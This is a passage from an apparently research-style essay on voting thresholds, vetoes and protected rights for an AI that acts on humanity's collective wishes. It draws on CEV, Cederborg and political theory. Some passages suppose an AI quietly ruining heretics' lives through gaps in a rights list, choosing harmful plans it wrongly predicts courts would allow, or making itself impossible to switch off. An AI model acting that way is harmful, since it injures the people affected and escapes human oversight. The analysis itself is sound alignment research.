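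The best argument for near-unanimity as a protection is that a threatened minority would have allies. Under a global 99% rule, a proposal to persecute 16 million people would fail if another 64 million, or 0.8% of everyone else, sided with them. No historical persecution that comes to mind had the support of 99% of humanity. Most had the support of a government and part of one country's population, so the rule would have stopped them if people outside that country had a vote and knew what they were voting on.

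But nearly everyone might accept a proposal that harms a minority if it doesn't look like persecution. For example, an AI might tie the seizure of one small people's land to a cure for malaria. The total harm can also exceed the benefit. A plan that gives 7.92 billion people $10 each and costs the other 80 million $1,000 each could pass with 99% support, yet it would leave humanity $800 million poorer.

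Majority domination could also happen in stages. A first proposal could strip 1% of the population of their property and their vote, and each later proposal could do the same to 1% of those who are left. Each could pass with the support of 99% of the people still entitled to vote, and after 69 rounds fewer than half of the original voters would remain. Anyone who saw this coming would reject the first proposal, but people who believed that each round was the last might not.

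### A solid majority

Near-unanimity prevents the best-known example of majority domination, the case in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* where a 51% bloc turns an AI against the other 49%. In head-to-head votes, any compromise the 49% propose loses to the bloc's favourite by 51 to 49, however strongly they object.

Adding chance to the options does not help. Scott Garrabrant, another AI researcher, proposed a version of the rule in which people vote on lotteries, such as a 70% chance of one future and a 30% chance of another. The bloc would choose a lottery with a 100% chance of the future it wants. Cederborg also suspects that solid blocs might be more common among extrapolated people than among real ones, since many people may value agreeing with the majority for its own sake.

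A 99% threshold stops a 51% bloc from dominating the other 49%, but a 99% bloc could still dominate the remaining 1%. The threshold cuts the number of possible victims from 3.9 billion to 80 million, but those 80 million are no safer than the 49% were under simple majority rule.

### When the threat of a lottery rewards hatred

The best-known way to make a majority bargain with a small minority is to make victory uncertain. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) suggested this for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Bostrom added this rule to remove the "artificial 50% threshold" that would give a majority bloc absolute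 power.

Yudkowsky adapted the parliament for CEV by having delegates represent people instead of moral theories. This mattered more than it seemed to, because delegates for theories that one person finds plausible would hardly ever want to torment each other, whereas among billions of people, some surely want to see others suffer.

Simple arithmetic shows how much power such people gain. Let *f* be the share of people who want to harm everyone else, and suppose the harm is *H* times as bad for each of the others as a good future would be good. If a good future is worth 1 to them, the lottery is worth (1 − *f*) − *fH*. They would rather give away any share of the future up to *f*(1 + *H*) than face the lottery. For a group of 1%, this works out as follows:

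| How bad the harm is, compared with how good a good future is | Most that the 1% could demand |
|---|---|
| No harm, they just want their own way | 1% of the future |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 49 times | 50% |
| 99 times | All of it |

In the 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky gives an example where 1% want a Hell that is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, which is just past the last row. He accepted this as more than enough reason not to start with a lottery. He added that anybody who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build CEV.

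Such a group might also settle for punishing fewer people instead of receiving resources. Cederborg imagines fanatics who want to punish all heretics, half of whom are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare the converts if they vote for a plan that punishes the other half. The converts accept because the alternative is a chance that the AI will punish them as severely as it can. A later vote might show overwhelming support for the plan. The bondholders of Anglo Irish Bank produced a 92% majority under a much milder form of the same pressure. In both cases, the agreement is mainly evidence of how bad the alternative was.

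One reader of Cederborg's earlier post objected that true fanatics were rare and that nobody would still want eternal torture after enough reflection. Yudkowsky gives a reason to hope so. He describes a man who wants to kill someone out of hatred but also wishes to become a person without hatred, and who would be horrified by his old plan if he became one. CEV would extrapolate the second wish and drop the first. But some people are proud of their hatred, and a few of them would be enough to cause a problem. Under the formula, if *H* is 100, one person in 10,000 could demand about 1% of the future, which is 101 times an equal share.

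The same reader suggested excluding fanatics. Excluding people generally makes it harder to agree on what an AI should do, but the reader thought fanatics were unpopular enough that excluding them would not be an obstacle. Whoever decided who counts as a fanatic would still have great power.

Another reader questioned the large values of *H*. If there is a limit to how bad anything can be for a person, then the severe punishment that the heretics accept and the maximum punishment that they fear may be almost equally bad, and the threat loses its force. Cederborg replied that a powerful AI could always think of something much worse than its victims could imagine. Yudkowsky's example does not depend on who is right, because a scale from −100 to 1 is also limited. A more promising suggestion is that future minds might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. *H* would then be 1, and the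 hateful 1% could demand only 2%.

A third objection was that a well-designed procedure would never reward threats. This is a good policy against people who threaten harm to get something else, because they stop once threats don't work. But sincere haters want the harm for its own sake, and would carry it out if the procedure ever gave them the chance.

The fault therefore lies mostly in the default, meaning what happens if talks fail. If the AI does nothing by default, people who hate others can refuse to cooperate but can't threaten anyone with Hell. Adding a 99% rule also prevents any group smaller than 1% from blocking the others. Cederborg correctly points out that removing the lottery restores the power of solid majorities, but under this rule only a majority of at least 99% has that power.

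### How much should strong feelings count?

Counting votes ignores how much people care. Under CEV, a strong wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60%. If the AI added up the strength of people's wishes, the 10% would win if each of them cared more than six times as much as each of the 60%.

Weighing how strongly people feel could protect groups far too small to block a 99% vote. Sixteen million people would outweigh everyone else if they cared 500 times as much. They might easily care that much if they stood to lose their lives while everyone else gained slightly cheaper energy. Arbital similarly argues that few people would get much pleasure from animal suffering in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small number who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

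It is difficult to compare one person's feelings with another's. Cederborg shows that one apparently fair method gives control to the most single-minded person alive. The method rescales everyone's scores so that they vary by the same amount across the available options, then adds them up. If someone likes exactly one of *M* options and finds all the others equally worthless, their scores hardly vary, so the method stretches them until the gap between their favourite and everything else is about √*M*. For an ordinary person who likes half of the options and dislikes the rest, the gap is 2. The single-minded person therefore counts for √*M*/2 ordinary people. An AI that could arrange the world in 2.6 × 10²⁰ ways, which is surely an underestimate, would do whatever that one person wanted even if the other eight billion all opposed it.

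This could happen even if nobody lied. If people report their own feelings, exaggeration makes matters worse, because anyone can say "I would rather die" without giving anything up. Bostrom's parliament partly solves this by giving delegates limited influence, so that those who use much of it on one issue have less left for others. This works well when there are many decisions and most people care about several of them, but badly for one decisive vote or against people who care about only one thing and will gladly use all their influence on it.

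An AI that could read minds would detect exaggeration, but it would still reward people who really were extreme. A movement that knew the rule would have reason to make its members more fervent, and parents might raise their children to feel as strongly as possible.

It is also hard to tell which strong feelings deserve protection. Cederborg describes two animal-rights activists who say the same things in public. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff wants that too, but above all he wants other people to be morally pure. Once he learns that many of them would keep eating meat even if fully informed, he wants them punished. A procedure that rewards the wish to harm would give one person like Jeff more power than a great many people like Todd.

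Yudkowsky's proposal offers a partial safeguard by making it easier for opposition to stop an action than for support to bring one about. Strong feelings could then serve mainly to block actions. The 16 million could prevent their own destruction, and Jeff could not order anybody's punishment. But the power to block any action is also what gave Bob his veto. If Bob's fury at an AI that cures malaria and ignores heretics counts as strong opposition, enough people like him could stop the cure. The AI would have to treat Bob's anger about what happens to other people differently from a victim's fear for their own life, and it couldn't tell them apart by intensity alone.

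### Whom does the default protect?

Any threshold above one half favours people who like things as they are. In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that this makes supermajority rules a poor way to protect the vulnerable, because powerful minorities can use a veto at least as easily as weak ones. In the United States Senate, where ending a debate takes three fifths of the members, opponents of civil rights bills used the filibuster to defeat them by prolonging debate.

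In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new voting system designed by a randomly selected assembly of citizens. The proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but failed because the government had required 60% across the province. In California three years later, 52.3% of voters were enough to take away the right of same-sex couples to marry. A 60% threshold would have preserved that right, but if a court had not already established it, the same threshold would have stopped 55% of voters from creating it.

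According to Schwartzberg's history of supermajority rules, they became popular as a remedy for the problems of unanimity. Medieval cardinals had been expected to choose a pope unanimously, and a high voting threshold let them settle on someone despite human error and lasting quarrels. People began using supermajorities to restrain majorities only in the past two centuries or so, and Schwartzberg considers them badly suited to that task. The arithmetic for eight billion people supports the same conclusion, since near-unanimity is excellent at preventing stray objectors from blocking a decision but does not reliably protect small peoples.

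The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority best. For example, eight people might be split into two groups of three and one group of two, each wanting a different policy. If five votes are enough to pass a proposal, any two groups can pass one, so the pair is as useful an ally as either trio. If six are needed, a proposal must have the support of both trios, and the pair loses all its influence. If seven are needed, all three groups must agree, so the pair can block new harms but can't escape an existing one. In general, a higher threshold can leave a person stuck with a worse arrangement, because they need more allies to overturn it.

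This argument depends on majorities that shift and on the chance to vote again. Neither would help the 49% against a solid bloc, and a later vote doesn't help once an AI has done something irreversible. McGann's point is much stronger against supermajority rules for changing what an AI already does. If an AI neglected one region when distributing medical care, a 99% threshold for changing its instructions would keep the neglect in place. Yudkowsky similarly feared in 2004 that if CEV required broad agreement even to change its own basic procedure, it would be stuck with whatever the programmers had first written, so he wanted compromise on ordinary rules but not on the rules for making them.

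Letting consent expire could reduce this danger. An AI that needed 99% support every few years to continue a programme could not use an old vote to entrench itself. This would not work for a gene drive, which continues to spread after consent has run out, or for a hospital system that people would suffer without.

Defenders of supermajorities reply that a bias towards the default may be justified. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* compares it to what people do when they know they tend to overeat and make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. Such a rule treats the options unequally but still gives each voter one vote. Qvortrup and Trueblood even argue that binding referendums on constitutional questions need a supermajority to achieve the equality that majority rule is supposed to provide. Schwartzberg herself accepts the bias in a few cases, including juries and some basic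 civil and political rights.

*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) explains when the bias arises and how to remove it. Criminal trials deliberately favour acquittal because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to acquit the guilty. Where there is no such reason to favour one side, a group could require the same supermajority for every option, including the status quo. In the mosquito example with a 90% threshold, the release would need 90 million votes, and so would a decision to leave the mosquitoes alone. If the vote split 83 million to 17 million, neither option would win.

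Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and always produce a decision unless the vote is exactly tied. A group that keeps the first two properties will leave some questions undecided, and for these Goodin and List suggest turning to judges or letting smaller communities choose for themselves. That could work if the AI were going to reorganise schools. With malaria, an undecided vote has the same effect as a vote against the release, because the disease continues either way. It is also hard for communities to choose separately when mosquitoes cross borders.

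Defaulting to inaction therefore needs a separate justification for each kind of AI decision. It is easiest to justify when the action would be irreversible and the situation without it is tolerable, and hardest when the people who gain from delay are already powerful and those who need the action are dying.

### One number for two purposes

Under any threshold, the smallest group that can block an action is one person larger than the largest group that can be overruled. A threshold that allows 16 million people to save themselves from persecution also lets any other 16 million demand payment for their consent, or insist that the AI punish heretics. Changing the threshold changes how large these groups must be, but it can't help one without helping the others, because a vote count doesn't show what the AI would do to whom.

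*When Should the Majority Rule?* draws a related distinction between the American Bill of Rights, which protects individuals, and the filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. Like the filibuster, a supermajority threshold gives a minority bargaining power only if it is large enough to block a decision.

In one of Cederborg's examples, the minority is a single man who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who does. Everyone else would prefer an AI to change his mind for him, and people disagree about nothing else. With eight billion people, the share in favour is about 99.99999999%, so the AI would alter him under any threshold in the table except unanimity. Cederborg thinks each person should instead have a say over which wishes about them the AI adopts. This would protect the man without letting him veto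 decisions about malaria.

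## What do protected individual rights add to a high threshold?

A single rule can combine a threshold with protected rights. The AI may take an action only if the share in favour, *s*, reaches the threshold *q* and everyone whose protected rights the action would breach has consented. Each of those people can veto the action even if everyone else agrees to it. Other people can vote against it but have no veto.

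Suppose the 100 million people in the malaria region set the threshold at 90% and list rights that protect each person's life, body, mind and home. Their AI proposes the gene-drive release, and 94 million people agree. That meets the threshold, so the AI checks whether the release would violate any of the listed rights. The release alters mosquitoes rather than people and takes nobody's home. A farmer who fears for the land voted no, but the list doesn't cover wild insects, so the farmer has no veto and the release goes ahead.

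The AI then proposes a drive to wipe out a midge that bites people but carries no disease. This wouldn't breach anyone's rights either, but only 71 million people agree, so the AI leaves the midges alone.

The AI also wants to test a malaria vaccine on all 4,000 residents of an island. 98 million people are in favour, but 60 islanders refuse the injection. The list of protected rights covers their bodies, so the AI may not vaccinate them. If the trial works without them, the AI can vaccinate only the other 3,940. If the trial needs the whole island, the 60 can stop it, as they could under unanimity.

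Votes alone would not have helped these islanders. They could have blocked the trial only if the threshold had been above 99.99994%, and at that threshold any other 60 people could have blocked the mosquito release.

### Matters that people keep out of the vote

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock separate ordinary public services, such as schools, from decisions that change human or property rights the community has already defined and accepted. They give a reason to treat the two differently, which is that the external-cost curve stays high until close to unanimity only for decisions about rights.

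They gave no formula for this curve, but 100(1 − *q*²⁰) has roughly the right shape. Suppose again that leaving the matter alone would make each person worse off by 24. On the straight line used earlier, 100(1 − *q*), the harm from being outvoted falls to 24 at a threshold of 76%. On the new curve, the harm is still 88 at a threshold of 90% and falls to 24 only at 98.6%. If the decision cost is the same as in the mosquito illustration, the harm and the decision cost together never drop below about 78. That is more than the 24 from leaving the matter alone, so no threshold is worth accepting.

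With costs like these, a person would rather keep the matter out of collective decisions entirely, as a protected right does. Buchanan and Tullock instead thought near-unanimity would be acceptable, because people would put up with a great deal of bargaining to avoid confiscation, so the decision cost might hardly matter.

The 20 per cent protest rule protects the owners near a site because they are the voters. If 100 million people voted on the same site, those owners' votes would make no difference. A protected right leaves the decision with the people it affects, however many other people vote.

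People who trust their list of protected rights can also accept a lower threshold for decisions the list doesn't cover. If the list removes the worst losses, so that the expected harm *a* falls from 100 to 10 while *b* stays at 1, the best threshold in the earlier formula drops from 90% to 68%.

### Laws that treat everyone alike

Buchanan and Tullock's other substitute for a high threshold is laws that apply to everyone equally. Their main examples are user prices, where the people who use a service pay for it, and benefit taxes, where those who gain more pay more. They write that in the extreme case the voting rule would hardly matter.

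An AI could follow a similar restriction, such as having to offer a vaccine to everyone on the same terms or share the cost of a project according to who gains from it. But a benefit tax would charge the most to the villages with the most malaria, many of which are poor.

Equal treatment protects people best when they want much the same things. A ban on knuckle-cracking could apply to everyone but burden only one man, and a majority that never fasts could forbid fasting for everyone. An AI with detailed information about people could also write a neutrally worded rule that singles out its target, such as a tax on land between two particular heights above sea level. People with unusual ways of life therefore need specific rights as well.

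### Voting no without vetoing

The combined rule lets people oppose an action without vetoing it, which can help a group use what its members know. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) shows this with a rule under which members vote yes, no or veto, and a reform passes if more than half of the group votes yes and nobody vetoes. Under ordinary unanimity, members can express a doubt only by blocking the reform.

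In their model, an odd number of people choose between a reform and the status quo. The reform is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has one piece of imperfect evidence about which it is. Some people want the reform only if it is good, and dislike adopting a bad reform as much as rejecting a good one. Others would lose from the reform whether it is good or bad. Everyone votes without talking to the others.

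Suppose nine doctors must decide whether to approve a drug, and one of them has seen a patient fall ill after taking it. If approval must be unanimous, this doctor's vote matters only when the other eight all vote yes. In that case the others have probably seen good results, so the doctor has reason to treat the bad result as a fluke and vote yes too. Every doctor who saw a bad result can reason this way, so a harmful drug may pass even though several of them saw warning signs. If some of them veto anyway, a single misleading result can block a good drug.

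With a veto as the third option, the doctor can vote no, which counts against the drug without blocking it. When good and bad news are about equally reliable, people do best to vote as their own evidence suggests. People who would lose from the reform whatever the evidence shows will veto it. The others can ignore the possibility of a veto when choosing between yes and no, because their choice matters only if nobody vetoes.

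Bouton and colleagues prove that this rule is at least as good as both unanimity and simple majority at passing only reforms that harm nobody, and always better than at least one of them. No one expects to do worse under it than under unanimity, even after learning their own interests and evidence. Similar results hold if the reform needs a supermajority of yes votes instead of a simple majority.

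*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports an experiment that tested the rule with 864 students in Bonn. A computer picked a blue jar or a red one, and each member of a group of nine privately saw one ball from it. The group then had to decide which jar it was, with red as the status quo. In the balanced version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the other version, the blue jar was 99% blue and the red jar only 30% red, so a single red ball was enough reason to choose red.

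| Rule | Wrong decisions, balanced evidence | Wrong decisions, one red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

With balanced evidence, nearly all the mistakes under unanimity came from rejecting a good reform. Players who saw a red ball vetoed 47% of the time, about twice as often as the theory predicted. When one red ball was decisive, the two rules with a veto did about equally well. Simple majority rule did much worse, because a player with strong evidence could not stop the others.

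Every player wanted the same outcome, so the experiment tested how well the rules combine evidence, not how well they protect anyone. The model also leaves out bargaining. A person who would accept the reform but vetoes it to bargain for a clinic has as much power under this rule as under unanimity.

If everyone in a large population had a veto, almost every proposal would be blocked, as under unanimity. In the model, blocking a reform is the right decision whenever it harms somebody, but an AI under such a rule would hardly ever act. The combined rule avoids this by giving a veto only to people whose listed rights are at stake.

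Under that restriction, a resident who discovers that the gene drive can spread to honeybees may have decisive evidence but can only vote no. That resident would have less need of a veto if they could publish the evidence before the vote. The students in Bonn could not talk to each other, but in Goeree and Yariv's experiment, discussion removed much of the difference between voting rules.

How a voting rule treats abstentions also matters. Bouton explains in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* that the European Union has had something like the three-vote rule for foreign policy since the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. Any government can veto a proposal or formally abstain, and the proposal fails if more than a third abstain. On most other sensitive matters, the EU treats abstention as consent.

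Silent consent can hide a great deal of opposition. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models groups in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects. A proposal can pass this way without any active supporters, because some members mildly like it, some dislike it too little to bother with a veto, and some would veto it if they weren't afraid of losing the others' cooperation later. The combined rule prevents this by requiring 90% of everyone to say yes. The AI should likewise not treat silence as permission to breach a right.

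### A say in what the AI wants for each person

Rights restrict what an AI may do to someone, but a clever AI that wants to hurt a person will look for ways around the restrictions. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg therefore argues that people need protection earlier, when the AI acquires its goals.

Cederborg imagines Steve, an ordinary man with no special influence over an AI project. What the AI wants for Steve matters most to him. If it wants him to suffer, it can target anything he cares about, including other people. An AI that takes its goals from eight billion people gives Steve almost no say in what it wants for him. Cederborg concludes that a safe AI must give each person meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about that person.

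This condition conflicts with the aim of building an AI that does what a group wants. Cederborg argues this using the knuckle-cracker again, now assuming that everyone agrees they all feel equally strongly about the matter and that nobody cares about personal autonomy in general. An AI that leaves the man alone is not doing what the group wants, while one that changes him violates the condition, because it has adopted a preference about him that he could not influence.

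Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and their cells. What is good for a person need not be good for their cells. Someone who wants to move their mind into a computer may be content for all their cells to die, and an AI that caused this would not necessarily have misread their wishes. In the same way, an AI could carry out a group's wishes perfectly and still do terrible things to some of its members.

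The example depends on the assumption that nobody values autonomy. Many real people would dislike an AI rewriting a harmless man's personality, so an AI that served their wishes might well leave him alone. But he would be safe only as long as others felt that way. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved the related result that no method of collective choice can simultaneously work for every set of preferences, always respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide a personal matter.

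The combined rule avoids Cederborg's conflict because it doesn't always follow the group's wishes. Anyone whose right a proposal would breach can block it, even if everyone else agrees. But the rule doesn't fully meet Cederborg's condition, since it limits the AI's actions and not its goals. An AI with a hostile goal has little room to pursue it if people vote on each action separately, but may have a great deal if they vote once for a broad goal and leave the details to the AI.

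Cederborg's condition also requires somebody to decide which preferences concern a person. It gives Bob influence over the AI's preferences about Bob, but no say over Dave's punishment. Bob could reply that making him live among unpunished heretics is a way of treating him. Cederborg admits that it will sometimes be unclear whether an AI meets the condition. Even an AI that clearly meets it might be unsafe, since Cederborg considers the condition necessary but not sufficient.

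### Who writes the list?

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) suggests negative rights as a starting point for the list. These rights protect people from interference, and include the right to life and the right not to be tortured. The paper leaves out positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as education, because countries disagree more about them and because there is no reason why every AI should have to provide schooling.

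Under this proposal, governments would negotiate a convention that listed the rights, and a court or similar body would interpret them in particular cases. An AI would learn to predict this body's decisions and drop any plan it expected the body to condemn. People could support the convention for religious, ethical or political reasons without agreeing on which reason was best.

Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to accept such limits, since no government wants dangerous AI attacking people in its streets. That is plausible for an AI that acts against the government's wishes, but much less so for one that the government uses against its opponents.

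The people who adopt the list of rights also need a voting rule. If 90% can adopt it, they can leave out the rights the other 10% most need, and the knuckle-cracker is unlikely to get his. If the list needs unanimity, Bob will veto any version that protects heretics. Buchanan and Tullock avoided this problem by starting with rights the community already accepted, though they conceded that nobody can define property rights once and for all.

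One practical answer is to start with protections that nearly every country already has in its laws, and to make rights harder to remove than to add. But adding rights can also do harm, because each new right gives some people a new veto. For example, a religious majority might add a right not to live among blasphemers.

The body that interprets the list of protected rights may have more power than the people who write it. Countries can agree on a phrase such as "security of person" partly because it leaves the hard cases open. If the majority appoints the judges, it may get rulings that give it what it could never get by amending the text.

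### When rights conflict

An AI that has never done anything violates no purely negative rights, so it always has at least one permitted option, which is to keep doing nothing. That option may still be terrible, since people can keep dying of malaria even though the AI interferes with no one.

This changes once people depend on the AI. If it runs a dam during a flood, it may have to choose which of two valleys to flood, and shutting itself down could drown both. Every option would then breach someone's rights, and there would be no time to ask for consent.

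Courts deal with most such conflicts by weighing one right against another, or against a public interest, and asking whether the interference with a right is proportionate to what it achieves. Lawyers call rights that courts may limit this way "qualified". A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, and courts do not weigh them against anything. Bajgar and Horenovsky think an AI could learn this balancing from past cases.

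Balancing brings back the danger that the list was supposed to remove. A court might let the AI vaccinate the 60 islanders by force because the trial could save thousands of lives, and their right would then depend on how many other people stood to gain. Bajgar and Horenovsky want rights to take priority by default, with any exceptions either written down in advance or decided by a legitimate public authority. It would make sense for the combined rule to keep a short list of absolute rights over body and mind, but let the AI override many property rights if it paid fair compensation, as Singapore's law allows for outvoted apartment owners.

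Another difficulty is that almost every action carries a tiny risk of killing somebody. If a right to life forbids all such risks, the AI can do almost nothing. One solution is to permit risks below a certain size, but *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* notes the lack of an adequate account of where to set the limit.

The size of the population makes the limit hard to set. If the AI is allowed to expose each person to a one-in-a-million risk of death, it may take an action that would kill about 100 of the 100 million people. A thousand such actions in a year would kill about 100,000. The limit would therefore have to cover the total risk the AI imposes on each person. It should probably also account for risks the AI reduces, since a successful mosquito release would make most people safer.

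Bajgar and Horenovsky propose instead that the AI assign a very large but finite penalty to breaching a right, and weigh the chance of a breach against the benefits of acting. The AI can then act despite a small risk of a breach, but it will also take an action that is certain to breach a right if the benefits are large enough.

### Too many vetoes or too few

If the protected rights are too broad, one person can again block an action, as under unanimity. If the list included a right to an unchanged natural environment, the farmer could stop the mosquito release despite the 94 million people who want it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of refusing, an action that affects the rights of ten people would get everyone's consent about 90% of the time, but one that affects the rights of 1,000 would get it about once in 23,000 attempts.

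van Elteren and Kleshnina find that when every member has a veto, the member least willing to let a proposal through determines how much it can demand. They compared this with the record of the Antarctic Treaty, whose members govern the continent by consensus. Among 366 proposals since 1991, members adopted 80% of those that revised an existing arrangement at the meeting where they first came up, but only 38% of those that would create a new one. New proposals may simply be more controversial, so vetoes may not explain the whole gap. Still, a list of broad rights could have a similar effect on an AI, which would go on adjusting what it already did while new and useful projects waited.

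A veto also does not produce a better proposal. In the second of Ali's experiments with language models, the agent whose group stood to lose vetoed all 83 harmful offers. If the rules had put that agent's own request to a vote, a plan that benefited everyone would have been on the ballot in all 60 games, though Ali did not test such a rule. Perhaps people who use a right to block an action could also be allowed to put an alternative to a vote. The 60 islanders might suggest moving the trial to another island, whose residents would then have the same right to refuse.

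Narrow rights can protect too little. Suppose a people of two million live on a river in the malaria region, and the AI proposes a dam that would destroy their fishing grounds and cover their burial sites. The dam would take nobody's life or home, so the listed rights don't protect them, and they are far short of the ten million votes they need to block it. A right to one's livelihood would protect their fishing, but it could also let any company veto a competitor's invention.

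### Harm that breaches no listed right

Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that behaviour can hurt people without breaching their rights, but their example is only mild offence. A capable AI could do much more harm. Suppose 90% of people tell it to make society more devout while respecting everyone's life, body, mind and home. The AI could make sure that heretics always heard about jobs too late, that their rents rose slightly faster than other people's, and that their friends kept meeting people they liked better. It could ruin a person's life this way without doing anything a judge would recognise as a breach.

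New rights could close some of these gaps. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention that Stuart Russell suggested a right to mental security, which would include a right not to be lied to by AI systems. Other researchers have suggested a right to psychological continuity, which would presumably cover the knuckle-cracker. But people usually recognise the need for a right after somebody has suffered without it, and by then a powerful AI might have done irreversible harm.

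An AI that relies on predicted court decisions might also choose a harmful plan because it wrongly predicts that a court would allow it. Suppose it considers a million harmful plans and correctly rejects 99.9% of them. It would still wrongly judge 1,000 to be acceptable. If harmful plans tend to achieve its goal more easily than harmless ones, the plan it chooses is quite likely to be one of those 1,000.

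A general ban on serious harm would cover more cases than any list, but Bob would say that seeing heretics go unpunished seriously harms him. Requiring a vote on specific actions may work better. Many people who would vote for a more devout society would not approve a plan to take away their neighbour's friends if the AI had to describe the plan honestly.

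## Should the threshold rise with the stakes?

If people vote on specific actions, a single threshold strict enough for gene drives would make it very hard to move a bus stop. Jean-Jacques Rousseau suggested a sliding scale in 1762, in *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*. He thought only the original agreement to form a political community needs everyone's consent, and people who refuse stay outside it. For later decisions, he thought the required share should be closer to unanimity for more serious questions and closer to half for more urgent ones. When people must decide instantly, "a majority of one vote should be enough".

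Rousseau advised basing the threshold on both the seriousness and the urgency of a decision, but did not explain how to combine them. The two conflict in some of the cases where a powerful AI would matter most, such as the release of an engineered virus.

Buchanan and Tullock's self-interested voter also wants a stricter rule where a decision could do more damage. But *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* adds that people may gain from using the same rule for many activities, so a sensible constitution might have only a few thresholds.

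In Yudkowsky's CEV, the more the AI decides for people, the more agreement it needs. Deflecting an asteroid would need little agreement, because it leaves people free to live in almost any way they like, while choosing a single language for everyone would need a great deal. But how much the AI decides for people doesn't always match how much they stand to lose. For example, an order to paint every front door green would be extremely specific but nearly harmless.

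### A schedule based on gains and losses

A simple calculation turns the idea into numbers. Suppose a share *s* of the population supports an action, each supporter gains *g*, and everyone else loses *l*. Per member of the population, the gains come to *sg* and the losses to (1 − *s*)*l*. The gains are larger when

*s* > *l*/(*l* + *g*).

The table applies this to the malaria region with its 100 million people.

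| Loss per objector, compared with gain per supporter | Threshold | Most people the rest could overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 million |
| 3 times | 75% | 25 million |
| 9 times | 90% | 10 million |
| 99 times | 99% | 1 million |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 100,000 |

In an earlier example, a plan gave 99% of humanity $10 each and cost the remaining 1% $1,000 each. Under this schedule, the plan would need slightly more than 99% support, so it would narrowly fail.

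The threshold depends only on the ratio of objectors' losses to supporters' gains. If objectors lose nine times as much as supporters gain, the threshold is 90% whether the gain is a dollar or a year of life. Larger stakes therefore raise the threshold only if losses grow faster than gains.

The schedule assumes that someone can measure different people's gains and losses in the same units. That is manageable for money and perhaps for years of healthy life, but much harder for a burial site or a way of life. Someone also has to estimate *l* and *g* before the vote, and people who supply their own estimates have a reason to exaggerate. If opponents can persuade the estimator that their losses are 18 times the supporters' gains instead of nine, the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%. The calculation also treats every vote as a reliable sign of who gains and who loses. A person who votes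 no only to get a clinic in return doesn't lose *l*, so the schedule sets the threshold too high when many people do this.

A more serious problem is that the schedule compares only total gains and losses. Suppose that 90 people take $900 from each of the other ten and share the money equally. Each of the 90 gains $100, so each loser loses nine times as much as each winner gains, and the threshold is 90%, which is exactly the support the robbers have. Any simple transfer from a minority to a majority has support exactly equal to the threshold, because the total gain equals the total loss. The robbery would fail only because it produces no net gain, and a small side benefit, such as a slightly better use for the money, would be enough for it to pass. A sliding threshold therefore still needs protected rights alongside it.

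The earlier two-cost formula, *q* = 1 − √(*b*/*a*), sets a rule for many future votes and accounts for the effort of getting people to agree, while the schedule sets a threshold for one proposal and ignores that effort. Starting from a 90% threshold, a hundredfold increase in the harm to the outvoted raises the two-cost threshold to 99% and the schedule's threshold to about 99.9%. The two-cost threshold is lower because each additional agreement becomes harder to get.

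### Which kinds of stakes should count?

Many decisions that people call high-stakes because of the possible harm also have large possible benefits. A gene drive might damage an ecosystem but also prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths a year. Severe possible harm is a reason for a higher threshold only if it outweighs the possible benefit. In an extreme case, objectors might die so that everyone else could have slightly cheaper energy. Even if each objector's loss were a million times each supporter's gain, the schedule would let eight billion people sacrifice about 8,000. A right to life handles that case much better than a 99.9999% threshold.

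Irreversibility is a stronger reason to raise the threshold, though permanent decisions can also have permanent benefits. Being able to cancel a plan that goes badly reduces the expected harm much more than the expected benefit. Suppose a plan lasts 20 years and gives each supporter one unit a year. It has a one-in-ten chance of harming each opponent by 90 units a year, and otherwise does them no harm. The expected loss is 180 units per opponent and the expected gain is 20 per supporter, so the plan needs 90% support to break even. If people can cancel it after one bad year, the expected loss falls to 9 while the expected gain falls only to about 18, so a simple majority is more than enough.

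The option to cancel is useless if the AI's first action makes the AI impossible to switch off. Inaction can also have irreversible results, such as deaths from malaria.

The number of people affected is a weaker reason to raise the threshold than it seems. If an action affects ten times as many people and divides them in the same proportions, the gains and losses both grow tenfold and the threshold stays the same. A larger population is also harder to get agreement from, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But an action that covers the whole world leaves no unaffected region for comparison, whereas if one island tries a gene drive first, everyone else can see what happens to the bees. So it would make sense to ask whether the AI could start somewhere small before arguing about what share of humanity must consent.

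Uncertainty raises the threshold when the unlikely outcomes are mostly bad. If each supporter would gain one unit and each objector would lose one, the threshold under the schedule is 50%. If each objector instead has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units and otherwise loses one, the expected loss is about 11 units and the threshold rises to 92%. Giving each supporter the same 1% chance of gaining 1,000 units would bring it back to 50%.

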